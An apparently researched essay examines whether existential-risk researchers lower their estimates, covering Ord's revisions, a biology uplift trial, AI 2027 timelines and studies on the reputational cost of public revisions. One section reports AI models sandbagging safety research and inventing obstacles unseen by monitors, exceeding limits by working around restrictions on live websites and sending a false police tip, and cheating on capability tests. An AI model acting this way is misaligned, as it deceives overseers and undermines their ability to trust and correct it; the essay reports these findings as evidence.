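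Conditional forecasts don't always show what a policy would achieve, however. If a government requires screening only after a frightening incident, countries with safeguards could be more dangerous than those without, even if the safeguards help. The 2021 study of reciprocal scoring described the same problem with mask mandates, which governments were more likely to impose where more people were dying. Its solution was to ask forecasters to suppose that a policy starts immediately and that nothing else changes at first. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is also testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

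Epidemics alone will not soon show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was right, but outsiders can already check whether forecasters change their estimates the way they said they would. An expert who gave the median answers before April 2025 and still estimates 0.3% should be able to name the safeguards that brought her estimate back down, or explain why the test result didn't raise it.

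## Have researchers of existential risk lowered any of their own estimates?

Some researchers have lowered their estimates, but usually only slightly, and rarely for the danger they are best known for warning about. Researchers have said that climate change is less likely to destroy humanity than they used to think, and that AI helped amateur biologists less in 2025 than they had feared. Several well-known people have become more hopeful that humans can keep control of advanced AI, though hardly any have published a lower numerical estimate. Useful questions about each case are what the person said before, what evidence changed their mind, whether they had said in advance that such evidence would count, and how allies and critics responded.

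### Toby Ord's review

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He reexamined four of the biggest in *The Precipice Revisited* in February 2024.

| Danger | Estimate in the book | Direction by 2024 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Lower emissions, and less chance that the climate is extremely sensitive to them |
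| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | War in Ukraine, an expiring arms treaty, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | Much faster vaccines, but weak institutions and little new spending on defence |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 | Mixed | Governments paying attention, but the largest companies racing each other |

Ord thought that most of the existential risk from climate change lay in the worst cases, and two of these had become less likely. The world was no longer heading for the emissions in RCP8.5, and scientists had learned more about how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. When he wrote the book, the IPCC gave a two-thirds chance that this warming would be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it would be higher. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and thinks it 95% likely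 that the warming would be below 5°C.

He also distinguished two kinds of good news. People had reduced the danger by cutting emissions, whereas the new figures for warming showed that the danger had always been smaller than scientists feared.

Ord doesn't seem to have said beforehand how far a narrower range would lower his estimate, and he gave no new number afterwards. He explained that he had rounded his earlier estimates, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and that none had moved that far. He had warned readers of the book about this, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. A figure of 1 in 1,000, rounded this way, can stand for anything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320, so the risk could fall by two thirds without changing the published number.

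Ord's climate change estimate was also an easy one to lower. Climate change made up less than 1% of the four risks added together, so he could have dropped it without weakening his case for worrying about the others. Some readers who shared his concerns already thought 1 in 1,000 was much too high. The revision looks honest, and he raised another estimate in the same talk, but it is weak evidence of how he would treat good news about AI.

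Ord did see some good news about AI. Language models were not agents pursuing their own goals, they had read a great deal about human values, and their abilities might level off near the human level because they learned from human writing. He weighed this against the race between companies and did not say whether the overall risk had risen or fallen. Companies have since turned language models into agents, and AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, so anyone who had lowered their estimate for those reasons would have had to raise it again.

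### Novices in a laboratory

The best example of people lowering an estimate after a test comes from biology. By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written questions about laboratory work, and many people feared that the models would soon help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

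The team randomly gave 77 of the 153 participants the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The team had registered its plan before the participants started.

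Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A result with no significant difference was therefore about 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if it had no effect. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should have lowered their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

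The trial was much stronger evidence against a large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 27%, as the typical forecaster expected, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people who had AI found it less helpful in the last week than in the second.

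### How people worried about misuse responded

Before the results were known, Active Site, which ran the trial, arranged for forecasters to predict them and to say how various results would change their estimates of the risk of a disaster. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

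| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

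This revision does well on all four questions. The forecasters had given a number, they had said in advance that a trial like this would matter, and a team with no reason to please them produced the evidence. They lowered their estimates only slightly, which was right for such an imprecise result. But they had seen each other's estimates by then, and their answers moved closer together, so some of the change may have come from copying.

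The forecasters' numbers were also rough. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. When asked to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. A result close to what someone already expects shouldn't double their estimate. Part of the explanation may be that only 5% succeeded without AI in the imagined trial, so the models made a bigger difference there.

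Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it had led several people to revise their estimates "somewhat downwards" and suggested that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. His concession is useful because he had worried about this danger himself. He added that the trial might understate what AI could do, because participants were slow to learn how to use it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and he wanted a new trial about every six months.

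Others who worry about misuse replied that novices were the wrong people to test, because AI would help a trained biologist with a few gaps in her knowledge much sooner. That is a fair point about the danger as a whole, but much of the concern before the trial was about untrained people, and the trial was evidence about them.

There was also contrary evidence from tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes a December 2025 finding by AISI, a British government institute, that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Planning laboratory work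 and doing it are different skills, so these results and the trial's can all be right. However, AISI also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the trial.

### Old models and a newer trial

The most common objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published some evidence for this objection in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing an important planning step. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

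The success rate in the practical part of that task may have been 41% rather than 21%. Poor advice from the models caused some of the failures that people had blamed on clumsiness, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. SecureBio, which exists partly to warn about this danger, offered this explanation after an inconvenient result. But the explanation predicts that a repeat with newer models should find a larger effect, and Lakatos would have counted that prediction in its favour.

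Nobody seems to have published such a repeat. Other laboratory studies are tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two, with eight and ten participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial, but it involved no laboratory work. Ten people had five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory project with a new model, Beam, and ten others did the same with a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero.

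This is mildly reassuring about what a beginner can plan in an afternoon. It can't show whether AI helps, since everyone had AI, or what would happen in a laboratory. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected about 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the full trial in 2026, or 11% in 2030. If the real figure is 25%, many of the people who lowered their estimates will have to raise them again.

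### AI 2027 moves later, then earlier

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone a few years later. At the end of December they released a new forecasting model with later dates. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

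The press took this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the original prediction as too optimistic about the speed of AI progress.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that news articles about the group's changed forecasts contained substantial errors. According to the paper, reporters compared the year the group had once thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive with a new median, the date by which the group thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. They also presented Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's.

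Confusing the most likely year with the median can greatly exaggerate a change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. If her median then moves to the end of 2030, it has moved by one year, but a reporter who compares the new median with the old most likely year will report a change of three years. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed the relevant figures very prominently. They also contributed to the confusion by naming the scenario after its most likely year.

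Then, three months later, they moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median estimates of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

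Some of the evidence behind the April change is easy to check. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people, and this length had been doubling faster than the authors had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to reach before it could automate coding, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That second change is a judgement that outsiders have little way to check.

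Critics also question what the authors count as progress. A writer at Second Thoughts objected that the authors' 65% figure for the scenario's pace mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. The writer added that, by the authors' own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted for that point. The objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, but it concerns an earlier stage than the November update.

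The authors had promised to revise their estimates in both directions, and they did so within a year. They publish their model so that anyone can change its assumptions. On the first three questions, this is about as good as forecasting gets. The press coverage was much less balanced, because a later date could be presented as the authors backing down.

### A later date is not a lower risk

None of these changes was a downward revision of the danger itself. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that highly capable AI will arrive by 2030, a 95% chance that it will arrive by 2100, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe soon after it arrives. Her estimates of the risk are:

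by 2030: 60% × 20% = 12%

by 2100: 95% × 20% = 19%

If she then halves the chance that it arrives by 2030, her first estimate falls to 6% and her second stays at 19%. A journalist could truthfully report that she had halved her estimate of the risk by 2030, and most readers would wrongly conclude that she had become less afraid of AI.

More time could also reduce the danger, if people use it to prepare. She might then lower the 20% as well, but that is a separate claim, and she should give separate reasons for it.

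### How hard is it to make AI safe?

The 20% in that example depends mostly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for faults in the company's alignment work, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He agreed that current models were mostly well behaved, but worried that researchers had not yet faced the hardest parts, such as supervising systems smarter than themselves, or training AI on long real-world projects in which gaining power helps it succeed.

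Jan Leike, who runs alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was unsolved but increasingly looked solvable. He pointed to falling rates of bad behaviour in audits of new models. He also argued that people only need to align a system that is good enough at alignment research to take over the work of aligning superhuman systems.

The two men largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about how much one can infer about later models from the good behaviour of today's. Suppose someone started with a 50% estimate that alignment is hard, and thinks this good behaviour was 95% likely if alignment is fairly easy. If they think it was 40% likely even if alignment is hard, their estimate should fall to about 30%. If they think it was 85% likely even then, because the hard parts come later, it should fall only to about 47%. Hubinger in effect argues that 85% is closer to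 the truth than 40%.

Leike's optimism is hard to count as a lower estimate. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 90%, a range so wide that almost any news would leave his estimate within it. His job at a company that sells AI also gives him a reason to be optimistic, but he left OpenAI in 2024 after complaining publicly that it was neglecting safety, so he has shown that he will give up a job to warn people.

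Other prominent researchers have changed their tone more than their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, up from his previous estimate of 10%. He has also said that his own estimate is above 50%, and that he gives a lower figure out of respect for less worried colleagues. In August 2025 he saw some hope in building AI with something like a mother's instincts towards people, but that December he told CNN he was probably more worried than two years earlier, because AI had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people.

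Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, said in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic because his non-profit was developing a safer design. He may be right, but founders tend to believe in their own projects, and his claim will be more credible once people outside the organisation have tested the design.

### The bad news of 2026

Later that year, researchers got evidence on some of the reasons people had been hopeful. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access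 for all its internal evaluations.

In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as making AI more capable. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap between the two kinds of task. Astra's gap grew during training, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

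This finding matters especially for Leike's argument because his plan relies on AI to do alignment research, and a model that quietly does that work badly is close to the worst kind of failure for such a plan. A milder interpretation is possible, because the drop went along with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. Hidden scruples are less frightening than hidden ambitions, but they still leave supervisors not knowing what the model is doing.

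Testing has also become harder. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, METR would not treat its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement of the model's abilities, because the model had cheated so much on the tests.

Both companies had commercial reasons to keep quiet about their own products, which makes their reports easier to believe. None of the incidents shows that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. How much the incidents should raise someone's estimate depends on what that person expected. Someone who had always predicted such behaviour has learned little. But by the averaging rule, anyone who lowered their estimate because models behaved well in 2025 has to raise it now, unless they can explain why only the good behaviour was informative.

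### Bias or evidence?

Few people have lowered their estimates of the danger from AI, perhaps because the evidence hasn't justified it. AI has improved faster than nearly everyone forecast, and the findings of late 2026 were mostly bad, so an honest researcher could have raised her estimate or left it alone. Another possible explanation is that researchers in the field respond readily to bad news and find reasons to dismiss good news.

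The cases above fit the first explanation fairly well. When a trial produced reassuring evidence, almost three times as many forecasters lowered their estimates as raised them. AI 2027 moved its dates later when progress seemed slow. Ord lowered one estimate and raised another. However, for most of these changes, the people making them had little to lose. Many of the forecasters in the biology survey were superforecasters whose careers don't depend on the danger, and Ord's reduction was for a risk that other people study. People who stopped fearing AI and left the field wouldn't appear in any of these cases.

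Comparing researchers with people who have no stake in the answer would help. If both groups see the same evidence and change their estimates in the same direction by similar amounts, the evidence is probably responsible. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some support for this, since superforecasters moved further than experts towards thinking that AI will be important. But nobody has shown the same pattern for estimates of danger.

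An experiment could test for bias more directly. Organisers could describe a laboratory trial to 200 researchers who worry about AI and biology, telling half that 5% of participants with access to AI succeeded and the other half that 25% did. All 200 would then rate the trial's design. If the first half complained much more than the second about the small sample and artificial conditions, they would be judging the method by its result.

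Even honest people would have reason to fault one trial more than the other. A surprising result is a good reason to suspect a mistake, and an old model's failure is weaker evidence about new models than an old model's success. The organisers should therefore ask participants beforehand what result they expect, and show the same descriptions to people who think the danger is small. If the worried group faults the reassuring trial more than its members' expectations can explain, and the unworried group does the same with the alarming trial, both sides are protecting their estimates.

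## What does a public revision cost those who make it?

Researchers who lower an estimate in public probably lose less respect than they expect to. In experiments, people mostly rate scientists who admit a mistake at least as highly as those who deny it. But people also think less of experts whose advice changes, and an organisation can lose its funding even if the public takes the news well. No published experiment seems to have tested the case where people known for warning about a danger announce that it is smaller than they said, and the nearest evidence comes from snow forecasts.

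### What scientists fear from their colleagues

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding, which was their own for about half of them and a colleague's for the rest. The scientist behind the finding then either posted online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or insisted that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5.

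Scientists who imagined their own finding failing rated the expected damage at 2.87, while those judging a colleague rated it at 2.24, a gap of about one standard deviation. They rated the damage to a colleague lower if the colleague admitted the mistake (2.09 rather than 2.38, or half a standard deviation). Scientists who imagined their own finding failing expected admission to make almost no difference.

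People probably overestimate how kindly they judge colleagues, which may explain part of the gap. Many participants also came through Twitter, where supporters of replication were especially active. Every scenario included a failed replication, so the study can show that admitting an error damages a scientist's reputation less than denying it, but not how much damage being wrong does in the first place.

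Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, did collect baseline ratings. They told 4,786 American adults that a researcher had published an interesting result, asked for ratings, and asked again after describing what happened next. The table gives some of the changes in ratings, measured in standard deviations.

| What happened next | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
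|---|---|---|
| Someone else confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

People considered researchers who published a failure just as capable as those who were right, and more ethical. They still believed the original result less, so they were judging the researcher and the claim separately.

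When someone else failed to replicate a researcher's finding, ratings of the researcher dropped slightly to moderately unless the researcher accepted the problem or investigated it. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites that drop as a sign that scientists' fears may be well founded. The drop is also compatible with the more cheerful reading, because a failed replication can hurt a scientist even if a good response more than repairs the harm.

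Respect doesn't guarantee a researcher a job, though. Ebersole and his colleagues also asked 313 psychology researchers to compare a scientist who produces boring but certain results with one who produces exciting but uncertain results. By a wide margin, they thought the first was the better scientist and the second was more likely to get and keep a job. A researcher who lowers her estimate could likewise gain her colleagues' admiration and still lose her grant.

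### Citations after a retraction

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,737 authors who had each retracted one paper. It compared citations to their 45,039 earlier papers with citations to similar papers by other people. When somebody else had reported the error, the earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year, rising to 12.5% after five years. When the authors had reported it themselves, their earlier papers had no detectable loss of citations.

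The average author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper lost. The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations whether or not the author owned up.

People who report their own errors have probably made more innocent ones than people whose errors are reported by others, so self-reporting may not be what protects their reputations. Suppose half of the errors that others report are frauds, which reduce an author's citations by 13.8%, and the other half are honest mistakes, which have no effect. The average loss would be 6.9%, as Lu and her colleagues found, even though an honest author would gain nothing by self-reporting. They acknowledge this possibility. Only 22% of retractions in their data were self-reported, so the two groups may differ in many ways.

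Staying silent may also be safer than these figures suggest. *Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half, but noted that a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. An outdated risk estimate is more like a finding that failed to replicate, because no journal will retract a paper for estimating in good faith that catastrophe had a 20% chance. Its author can leave the estimate uncorrected and continue to be cited.

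### Saying nothing is an option too

The public also seems to tolerate self-criticism by researchers. In two studies reported in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), 702 German speakers read invented interviews with psychologists. Participants in the first study rated a researcher who doubted his earlier findings higher for integrity and goodwill than one who said he had no doubts, and about the same for expertise and credibility.

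The second study added a researcher who said nothing about doubt. On a six-point scale for integrity and goodwill, the doubter scored 5.00, the silent researcher 4.79 and the confident one 4.23. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so compared with silence, expressing doubt had helped little and denying it had done harm. The same might be true in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study, which compared admission only with denial. A researcher who privately lowers her estimate can stay silent, and these results give her no strong reason to speak up.

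A promise to work differently had a clearer benefit. A researcher's future work scored 3.46 for credibility if he rejected reforms to make research more open, 3.76 if he was undecided and 4.31 if he promised to adopt them. But in the first study, promising to adopt some reforms helped as much as promising to adopt many. If this is true in general, listeners should be wary of a field that announces a modest reform along with its new estimate.

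### Giving a range at the start

Researchers could soften the effect of a later revision by saying from the start that their figure is uncertain. This loses them little trust at the time if they express the uncertainty in numbers. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, using figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and climate change. Adding a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and left trust in its source almost unchanged. Saying in words that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the figure and 0.21 for its source.

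They then tested a range in a real BBC News article about unemployment. The 1,531 readers who answered their survey trusted the figure and the statisticians about equally whether or not they saw the range. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source.

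Averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes older studies in which officials gave ranges for environmental health risks. Giving a range made the officials seem honest and competent to between 25 and 49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to between 8 and 20%.

None of those studies included a revision. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, added one in an experiment with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants read about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or safety, and others also saw a range. Later they learned that the true figure was at the bad end of the range. In the safety version, the figure for serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 people to 6 in 10,000.

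People who had seen a range for the vaccine's effectiveness were more willing to get vaccinated after the bad news than people who had seen a single figure. The safety results were in the same direction but not quite significant. The range barely changed how effective people thought the vaccine was, and apparently helped by making the news less surprising. It could help only because the new figure fell inside it, so a field that estimates a risk at "between 10 and 30%" gets no such protection when it lowers the estimate to 2%.

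### When the advice changes

People think less of scientists when reminded that official advice has changed. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021), 300 Canadians and Americans read about COVID-19 guidance. Half the descriptions emphasised what had stayed the same and half what had changed, such as the early advice against wearing masks. People who read about the changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale. Canadians who read about the changes were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app.

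In a second study with 1,399 people, some first read a short warning that guidance changes because the evidence improves, and were asked to imagine being a health official. Reminders that guidance had changed then no longer harmed their view of the health authorities.

It matters that most of the new guidance treated the virus as more dangerous than the old guidance had. Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, in *When guidance changes*, also studied a rising threat. They reminded some of their 1,900 American participants that President Trump had played down the coronavirus before acknowledging the danger. According to Gretton and his co-authors, those reminded found the government less credible and moved their forecasts of deaths less towards the official projection.

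Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner reported in 2020, from five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, that reversing a COVID-19 projection reduced trust in science. As Stedtnitz and colleagues describe the study, participants learned that deaths were worse than scientists had projected, so it doesn't prove that lowering an estimate is dangerous, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Kreps told PsyPost that scientists should present a model as a simplification and their best estimate.

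An audience might react quite differently to news that a danger is smaller than previously estimated. Some people would be relieved, while others would resent having been frightened, especially if they had paid for precautions. Experiments in which the news got worse can't establish how common each reaction would be.

### Lowering a snow forecast

Burgeno and Joslyn tested revisions in both directions in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. In their first experiment, 363 students advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw one forecast of Wednesday's snow on Monday and another on Tuesday, then learned how much had fallen. Half of the revised forecasts went up and half went down, for example from 6 inches to 4.

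Changing the forecast lowered trust by 0.24 standard deviations, while being wrong lowered it by 0.79. So forecasters who stick to an outdated warning to look consistent risk a larger loss of trust to avoid a smaller one. Burgeno and Joslyn think this happened in Washington State in October 2016. Forecasters had warned of historic winds on Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly falling, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast, and people criticised them heavily when the extreme winds never came.

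Forecasters can weigh the penalty for revising against the larger penalty for being wrong because everyone finds out on Wednesday whether it snowed. A researcher who overestimates the chance of extinction by 2100 may never face the penalty for being wrong in her lifetime, but she can face the penalty for revising this week. Her position is closer to the forecasters' when the danger she studies has a near date. Carl Sagan, for example, had to admit after the Kuwaiti oil fires that his forecast about them had failed.

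### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they first seem to, because they asked different people about different things.

| Study | Who judged | Who found the problem | Did an estimate of a threat fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetterman and Sassenberg | Scientists | Another laboratory | No |
| Ebersole and colleagues | Public, students and researchers | The researcher or someone else | No |
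| Lu and colleagues | Scientists, through citations | The authors or someone else | No |
| Altenmüller and colleagues | German-speaking public | The researcher | No |
| Gretton and colleagues | Canadians and Americans | Scientists and officials, over time | No, it mostly rose |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues | British public | The manufacturer | No, prospects got worse |
| Burgeno and Joslyn | American students | The forecaster | Yes, in half the revisions |

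People reacted most favorably when a named scientist admitted a specific error. In Gretton's study, readers learned only that the experts had changed their advice, without anyone admitting anything. Who explains a revision first may therefore matter a good deal. If researchers don't explain their own revision, journalists will, and they can get it badly wrong, as some did with the revised dates in AI 2027.

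The questions also measured different kinds of respect. Admitting doubt improved perceived honesty the most, while reminders of change did the most harm to perceived expertise. A downward revision could therefore make a field look more honest but lead people to take its next warning less seriously. This would harm a group whose job is to warn people, and a survey of whether people like humble scientists would not detect it.

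### When polio went away

For an organisation, the greater fear is losing its reason to exist. The best-known example is the March of Dimes, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Roosevelt had lost the use of his legs to what doctors diagnosed as polio. The charity collected small donations from millions of people, cared for patients and paid for research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine and the huge trial that tested it.

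In April 1955 evaluators announced that Salk's polio vaccine had worked in its trial. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,600 in 1957. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity now called the March of Dimes, had nearly achieved its aim, and it still had staff, a famous name and some 3,000 local chapters. In 1958 it announced that it would work on birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases. It soon dropped arthritis and later made premature birth a main concern.

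Polio had been dangerous and the vaccine made it rarer, so this differed from the downward revision Sagan faced. The charity also had no reason to hide the good news, since it had funded the vaccine and could take credit for it. An institute that finds the danger it studies was never very large has no comparable success to claim.

But the charity's publicity, with its posters of children in leg braces, had done a lot to make the danger of polio look larger than it was. The historian David Oshinsky wrote in *Polio: An American Story* (2005) that polio was never the raging epidemic the media portrayed. Even at polio's height, accidents killed about ten times as many children.

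Critics say the charity invented a new purpose to keep itself going. The sociologist David Sills was more sympathetic in *The Volunteers* (1957), a study published before the charity had chosen its new aims. Sills found that many volunteers valued the organisation for more than its fight against polio, and thought it could move on to another goal. Birth defects were a serious and neglected problem, and dismantling a national network of volunteers only to build another would have been wasteful.

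The two sides could ask whether a donor with the same money, but no staff to keep employed, would have chosen the new cause. If so, the cause is probably sound. Outsiders should be more suspicious if it makes sense only because the organisation already exists. NASA's move from large asteroids to smaller ones does fairly well on this test.

An organisation that can change missions is also more believable about its first one, because its staff have other work to go to. But outsiders may never see it lower its estimate of the original danger. In 1991, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, back to 17 minutes to midnight, its furthest ever. The *Bulletin* later added climate change and other threats, and the Clock has moved much closer to midnight since 1991. Because the Clock has no stated probability and no fixed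 list of dangers, nobody can tell how much of that movement comes from changed estimates and how much from the added threats.

### Paying people who may end their own jobs

Funders could weaken the link between the size of an estimate and an institute's income. Suppose an institute has an 80% chance of winning another five-year grant if it keeps its estimate high, and a 30% chance if it lowers it. In years of funding, it can expect:

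80% × 5 = 4 years if it keeps the estimate high

30% × 5 = 1.5 years if it lowers it

Honesty costs it 2.5 years of funding. Now suppose the funder promises a closing grant worth 2.5 years if it doesn't renew, so that staff can finish their work and find other jobs:

(80% × 5) + (20% × 2.5) = 4.5 years

(30% × 5) + (70% × 2.5) = 3.25 years

The cost of honesty falls by half, to 1.25 years. The closing grant would have to be as large as the renewal to remove that cost completely, and few funders would agree to that. Funders also shouldn't pay the grant only to institutes that lower their estimates, because a large enough grant would then reward institutes for declaring a real danger over.

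Longer grants help too, but mainly in their early years. A researcher with four years of funding left can publish an unwelcome result fairly safely, while one whose grant ends in six months has a reason to wait. A funder could instead decide on renewal before seeing the result, based on the question and the method.

Another approach is to accept funding from groups that want opposite answers. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, began in 1980 with roughly half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. When industry challenged a Harvard study linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyse the data. The team largely confirmed the original result in 2000. The confirmation was convincing partly because the carmakers who helped pay for the institute would have preferred the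 opposite result.

This is harder to copy for existential risk. AI companies would gladly fund half of an institute that studies whether AI is dangerous, but splitting the budget equally wouldn't give the two sides equal power, because the companies would have far more money than the other side and could withdraw it at any time.

### Separate assessors and fixed dates

The Health Effects Institute also uses one committee to oversee research and another to review the results. An institute that studies a danger could similarly separate the people who estimate the risk from those who campaign about it. Its campaigners could still argue that a 2% risk calls for strict safeguards, but they wouldn't set the estimate themselves.

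Risk assessors can be kept too separate from decision-makers. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. But it advised against putting the two jobs in separate organisations, because assessors who lose touch with the decisions may answer questions that nobody needs answered. In a small field, separate organisations also won't make assessors independent of campaigners if both groups come from the same few universities and socialise together.

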